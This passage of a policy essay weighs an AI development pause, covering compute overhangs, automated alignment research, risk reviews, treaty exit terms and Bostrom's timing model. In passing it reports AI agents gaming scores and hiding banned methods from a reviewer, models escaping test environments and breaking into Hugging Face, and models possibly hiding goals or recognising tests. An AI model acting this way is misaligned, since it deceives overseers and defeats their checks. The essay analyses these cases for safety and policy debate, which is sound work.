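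Better methods add to the problem, because algorithmic efficiency also triples every year at the rate MIRI's draft cites. Under a cap on the size of runs, companies could keep applying new methods to runs of the legal size, so effective compute would rise ninefold during a two-year pause and ninefold again when it ended. If governments banned any model more capable than today's, both kinds of progress would build up unused, and the jump at the end could be 81-fold. That figure is probably too high, since researchers would find fewer good methods if they couldn't test them on large models.

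### How fast the hardware would grow

Estimates of growth vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports a doubling every six months, which would make the two-year jump sixteenfold. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, used a measure that grows much more slowly, the computation that a given sum of money buys. It doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, a rate that would make the two-year jump only 1.7-fold.

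The gap between these figures suggests that most of the growth in training came from higher spending rather than better chips. The size of a hardware overhang therefore depends largely on whether companies would keep buying chips during a pause. They might, to serve more customers with existing models. But if investors fled the industry, as Leicht fears, companies would probably buy few new chips and the overhang would be small.

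A company might also choose to scale up in steps rather than all at once. A training run nine times larger than any before it would be expensive and risky, so engineers would want to test the design at smaller sizes first, though competition would push them to hurry.

Even during the pause, more hardware would make existing models more useful. Belrose pointed out that a model does better when it can try many ideas and check its own work, which takes computing power but no further training.

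### Belrose's case that safety research needs new models

Belrose objected to a pause for several reasons, including a fear of global tyranny, but her most relevant objection for safety research was about feedback. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to watch how it behaves, correct it and look again. A pause in 2023 would have forced them to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought companies could already align fairly well.

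Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers who worried about advanced AI had nothing like a general-purpose system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thought this work had achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and speculation to become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it.

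She also doubted that governments could stop capabilities research without stopping alignment research. Training chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests also made them better products. Safety experiments would take longer if officials had to approve them in case they advanced capabilities.

Other participants disputed her account of the early research. Daniel Filan replied that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from that period, got some things right and even described something like the direction the field later took. Astral Codex Ten concluded that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points, but that most of his guesses about practical research now seemed outdated.

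Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes questioned whether GPT-4's good behaviour showed that alignment was going well. An AI could say nice things to the people who control it while secretly having other goals. Researchers could then keep correcting the behaviour they saw without learning anything about what the system would do with more power. The debate did not resolve this question.

People who favour a surgical pause accept that researchers learn more from advanced models. They conclude that the pause should come as late as possible, just before AI becomes dangerous.

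Belrose's argument against a pause is weaker now than in 2023. During a pause, researchers would keep access to today's models, including the kind that escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, so they would have plenty left to fix. Researchers also need time to study a model's faults, and if a company replaces its model every few months, they may not finish before the next arrives. But if some faults appear only in much stronger systems, studying today's models for longer will not reveal them.

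### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei says his question about a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" In 2023, he thought there was no good answer, because the models could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, manipulation or hacking. Studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

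He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he expects an extra year or two to make so much difference. The public would also have more time to decide how people should use AI.

Amodei's view of what research needs is therefore close to Belrose's, though they reach opposite conclusions about slowing down. Next year's models will probably be even more informative, so the same reasoning could justify waiting for them before slowing down. Amodei would have to reply that those models will also be more dangerous, and that at some point the risk of building a more informative model outweighs what researchers would learn from it. He thinks that point is near. He has not shown that today's models resemble superintelligence closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

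Lifland's estimate of many years already allows for the companies' plans, which he calls "nebulous", to speed up safety research with AI. He also wants high confidence that superintelligence will be safe, which is a stricter test than greatly reducing the risk. But the stricter test doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

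Mowshowitz calls the view that competent work and moderate caution are enough the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he does not think the same approach will be adequate for superintelligence.

Neither side has published a calculation that would settle how long the research will take. The answer depends heavily on how much of it AI can speed up. Suppose the research would take ten years at today's speed. If AI made all of it five times as fast, it would take two years. If AI could speed up only half of it, it would take six years, five for the half AI can't speed up and one for the other half. Even an infinitely fast AI could not then get the total below five years.

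### AI agents as safety researchers

The best evidence for a large speed-up comes from an August 2026 paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to reduce ten common faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users when they are wrong. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

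Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and get a score before trying again. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's score on every test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

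For all ten faults, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. However, in separate runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

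Another experiment came closer to what companies would need for each generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data raised the early version's score on a simulated safety audit to 65%. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

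A monitor also caught the agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a banned method from the reviewer. These agents made little effort to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might manipulate the tests themselves.

Much of this work could continue during a pause. By the same arithmetic as for the hidden chips, 30 minutes on one chip is about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/5,000 of the level at which MIRI's draft would require a report. The draft's restrictions on research could be a bigger obstacle, because a better way to train honesty into a model might also count as a better way to train models. Regulators would need to approve such work quickly or exempt it.

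Chen and colleagues expect progress on harder problems to be slower. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers could not test hundreds of fixes in a weekend. Alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A pause would help most with this kind of work, because its experiments are slow however many ideas the agents have.

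### Judging research that has no score

The agents could improve quickly because tests told them whether a method worked. Much safety research has no such test, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make that judgment.

Baig and colleagues had a model write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements where the researchers were highly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and a model had to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred.

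The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 points either way, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

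The human figures are not very reassuring either. Baig and colleagues estimated that, before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. If experts often disagree about which projects are promising, they could spend much of a pause on the wrong ones. The benchmark also measures agreement between experts, not whether a project would succeed.

AI could make this worse by producing convincing research that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues, warns that even if AIs doing alignment research don't sabotage it, their work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. A company would then fail to align its next model while believing it had succeeded. The same mistake could persuade governments to end a pause too early.

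### Measuring the risk that remains

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's existing models are safe enough. Among other things, it argues that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has found. Part of the case rests on experience with Anthropic's earlier models. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

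That last limitation makes an overhang more worrying, because experience with earlier models is a better guide when the next model is only slightly larger. After a ninefold jump, a company would have to rely on that experience even though it would be less informative.

In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

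The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. A second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more access to the company's data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold.

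If the main protection against harm from AI is that models have limited abilities, each stronger model weakens it. This is a better argument for pausing than any forecast of how quickly safety research will advance, because a pause would preserve that protection even if the research went badly. The protection would last only while nobody found ways to get much more capability from existing models.

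### Which pauses avoid an overhang, and what they would need

A cap on training alone is more likely than other designs to end in a jump, and the jump grows with every year the cap lasts. At the growth rate in the example, a six-month pause would lead to a jump of only 1.7 times. Waiting periods lead to only a small jump because companies keep training during them.

A cap on the share of computing power spent on capabilities has a more predictable effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap cuts that share from 64% to about 20%. Capabilities research would still get more computing power as the company bought more chips, so ending the cap would multiply the computing power for that research by 3.2 (64 ÷ 20), however long the cap had lasted. The drawback is that capabilities would keep improving while the cap was in place.

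A long halt could avoid an overhang if governments also limited chip production and research into better methods, then raised the limits gradually. But inspectors would struggle to tell whether researchers were saving up new methods, so even a well-run halt would probably end with some jump in capabilities.

During a pause, researchers would first need better ways to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to pass them. Without better measures, nobody could tell how much a year-long pause had reduced the risk.

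They would also need to look for faults that are rare or take days to appear, and build tests that models do not recognise as tests. AI agents could then work on fixes, while people check the results that no test can score. This work takes chips, money and access to the strongest existing models, so a pause that drove the companies out of business could also end much of the safety research it was meant to make time for.

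## Whether a pause could end, and what it would cost

Researchers could always use another year to look for rare faults, so somebody has to decide when a pause has lasted long enough. Supporters of a pause mostly worry that governments would end it too early. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett worried that it would last too long. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

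### How a short pause could become a long one

Barnett describes three routes to a pause like that. Governments might ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a pause they meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Or regulators might keep tightening the rules until nobody could follow them and still make money. Barnett's example is American nuclear power, which is legal but has hardly grown since 1990.

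He expects governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubts that companies could meet a strict standard of proof even in decades. People worried about their jobs would also defend the pause. Governments might be afraid to end a long pause because capabilities could then jump suddenly.

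In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this kind of delay to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always prefers to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about an international body that could choose the date freely.

A commenter who favoured a moratorium told Barnett that strict rules on dangerous systems should last forever, with experts approving particular kinds of AI as they became safe. Barnett opposed a ban on building the technology at all, but he did not object to permanent rules of this kind if people knew how to write them.

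### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Barnett sorts past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. The first group includes the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and the 2014 American pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The second group includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground and the bans on human cloning and on genetic changes that children would inherit.

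The history only partly fits his account. The recombinant DNA pause fits it well. Biologists called for the pause themselves, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and soon resumed most of the work under safety rules. The gain-of-function pause covered only federal funding for research on certain viruses, and it lasted three years. In 2025 the US government suspended funding for some of this research again.

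The nuclear example fits worst. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. It exploded the most powerful bomb in history that year, as Jeffrey Heninger notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, his 2023 reply to Barnett and other critics of a long pause. The moratorium had collapsed before the 1963 treaty banned such tests.

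Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops officially ended in 2004, but European farmers still grow very few of these crops. The case fits neither group and is closer to Barnett's third route.

These cases differ in who controlled the restart and whether research could answer the objection. The biologists who stopped in 1974 wanted to resume their work and helped write the rules that let them. Better containment makes a laboratory accident less likely, but many people would object to cloning a person even if it were perfectly safe. The bans that lasted also required fairly little sacrifice. Nuclear powers could still test underground, and few people lose much from a ban on human cloning.

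AI has features of both groups. Companies would want to restart, and giving up the technology would be expensive, so pressure to end a pause would be strong. But superintelligence has no known equivalent of better containment, and many people who oppose AI have objections that safety research cannot resolve. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a general political campaign that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. If he is right, the mass movement that PauseAI wants would make a pause easier to achieve but also harder to end.

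Barnett's examples are too few to establish how likely a lasting ban is. His range of 10% to 50% is a personal judgement he made before the current bills existed.

### Whether a long pause needs a world government

Barnett thinks keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would probably require a world government and perhaps a global police state. Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, possibly richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less by becoming one. Some countries might refuse to join, and the others might have to go to war to make them.

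Enforcement would also get harder as AI became cheaper to build. Barnett uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft agreement sets its limit at the same number of operations. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even an international ban that made hardware about ten times as expensive might cause only a decade's delay. To stop people from developing better methods as well, the authorities would have to police what people normally regard as free speech.

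Nora Belrose, whom Heninger quotes, worried that the global government needed for a ban would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny", which she considered an existential catastrophe itself. Barnett adds that the effects of such tyranny could outlast the pause, just as communist rule still affects how people vote in eastern Germany. He does not accuse campaigners of wanting a police state, and would accept one himself if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

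Supporters of a pause reply that governments already control nuclear material, chemical weapons and biological weapons without a world tyranny. They say large data centres are no harder to control at present.

Both sides may be right, but about pauses of different lengths. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 advanced chips today, and inspectors can reliably find sites with more than 1,000. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds every year, the run would need only 1,000 chips after 4.2 years. If restrictions on research slowed that progress to a tenth of its usual speed, it would take 42 years. Inspecting data centres would be enough for a pause of a few years, but a pause of several decades would depend on controlling research, which threatens ordinary freedoms much more.

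Heninger thinks ordinary institutions could manage even a long pause, and uses American nuclear power as a precedent. No American reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. In 1973 officials expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulation held the industry back without a police state. Progress slowed abroad too, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. Heninger expects AI methods to improve much more slowly once money and talent have moved to other industries.

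That is a good reply to anyone who expects recent progress in AI methods to continue through a long pause. But most of Heninger's evidence covers about 50 years, and some of it is discouraging. The Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them, and about ten countries now have nuclear weapons. A stolen AI model would also be far easier to copy than a reactor.

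Another commenter told Barnett that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would rather give up the pause than live under it. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. That makes repression within some countries plausible, but a single world tyranny would need rival powers to submit. The pause seems more likely to collapse than to lead to that. Barnett also accepts that AI itself could help a totalitarian government, so ending a pause has political risks too.

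### Who decides when the aim is met

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke examines how an agreement should end. He looked at eight groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defined what would count as achieving its aim. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

| Treaty | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then two years' notice | Several members broke it and Japan gave notice to end it |
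| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with one extension | Russia suspended its participation and the treaty expired |

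The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports Barnett's view, because its fixed term became permanent. The naval and missile treaties support the more common fear that a powerful member will leave once the limits no longer suit it.

The parties to an AI agreement would first have to settle its purpose. One government might mainly fear rogue AI and another unemployment, so evidence that persuaded one to end the pause might not persuade the other. The aims could also expand. *What happens after we stop AI* suggests using an indefinite pause to improve collective decision-making and write a new bill of rights for the information age. These may be good ideas, but nobody could say when that work was finished.

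Finke considers several tests for relaxing the limits. A fixed date is easy to check but gives no evidence that AI has become safer. A period without serious incidents is only weak evidence about stronger systems, and anyone who wanted the pause to continue could stage an incident. Members could ask a council of experts to estimate the risk of extinction over the next 25 years, but governments might disagree with the experts about how much risk to accept.

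Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

The hybrid agreement that Finke recommends would last five years. It would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, which would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

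This makes an accidental permanent ban unlikely, but it gives a lot of power to any government that wants to resume. If every member has to agree, that government can reject the conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. If a treaty has no exit clause, one government could instead keep the pause in place, because the general law of treaties normally requires everyone's consent to end it. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of members could be enough, but the United States and China would probably both insist on being in it.

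Members could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months. A shorter notice period makes joining safer, but gives the remaining members less time to react when one leaves.

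### The cost of waiting

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, it might have saved some of the people who would die during a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Even a very successful AI would not save them all right away, since new treatments need trials and factories. Existing AI could also keep helping medical research during most kinds of pause, so the loss would be the additional progress that stronger AI would have brought.

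Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and launching carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

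(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But people could also wait while researchers made AI safer, so Bostrom does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk from AI outweighs the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 45%, which raises the chance of surviving a launch by five percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also causes a loss of about 1.25 points. The gain from each further year shrinks until it equals that year's loss after 9.4 years, when the risk is still nearly 19%.

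*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for other cases:

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

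A higher initial risk justifies a longer wait. A moderate rate of safety progress also justifies a longer wait than a very slow or very fast one. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, the safety work is soon done.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. He then recommends moving quickly towards advanced AI and pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. This resembles the surgical pause from the 2023 debate.

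### Whose interests count

Bostrom's model counts only people alive today, and measures their interests mainly by the length and quality of their lives. These people would not all want the same date, because those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry than those who are young and comfortable. Bostrom says he would not defend this way of counting as a complete ethics, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

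In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to publishing the calculation without that other half, because policymakers might act on it. He also thinks the calculation misrepresents what living people want. Many care about future generations, and he expects most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

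A commenter on the paper argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. When another commenter raised people's concern for their children, Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who have less time to wait. His reply addresses concern for family, but not the view of people who simply don't want humanity to end.

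The medical assumption also matters a great deal. If *L₀* is life expectancy without superintelligence, *L₁* is life expectancy after a successful launch, and *k* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for 10% a year), Bostrom's basic model recommends launching when the risk has fallen to:

(*L₁*/*L₀* − 1) ÷ (*L₁*/*L₀* + *kL₁*)

This figure falls from 18.6% to 6.4% if life expectancy after launch is 60 years instead of 1,400. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait grows from eight months to almost eleven years.

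Counting future people changes the calculation further. If the survival of humanity matters far more than who is alive to see it, the main harm from waiting shifts from ordinary deaths to the risk that something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021) studied this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If *h* is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to *h* ÷ (*h* + *k*).

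The table compares these views, assuming safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The first two rows are Bostrom's results, and the others follow from the two formulas. The 0.1% and 1% figures are invented for illustration.

| What counts | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, who could live 1,400 years | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, but valuing later years 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
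| People alive today, who could live 60 years | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly chance of another disaster | 29 years | 38 years |
| The same, plus a 1% yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent | 7 years | 16 years |

Barnett doubts that future people should count for so much. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Barnett replies that this argument treats living people as replaceable and assumes that a long delay would not change what our descendants value. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also disputes that extinction needs a different kind of analysis from other risks.

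The last row of the table assumes a permanent ban is as bad as extinction, because Barnett argues that never building advanced AI could also permanently limit what humanity achieves. Someone who thinks people could flourish without superintelligence would reject that comparison and use the row above. For anyone who accepts the comparison, even a 1% yearly chance of a permanent ban shortens the best wait from 29 years to seven, so the case for a long pause depends heavily on a reliable way to end it.
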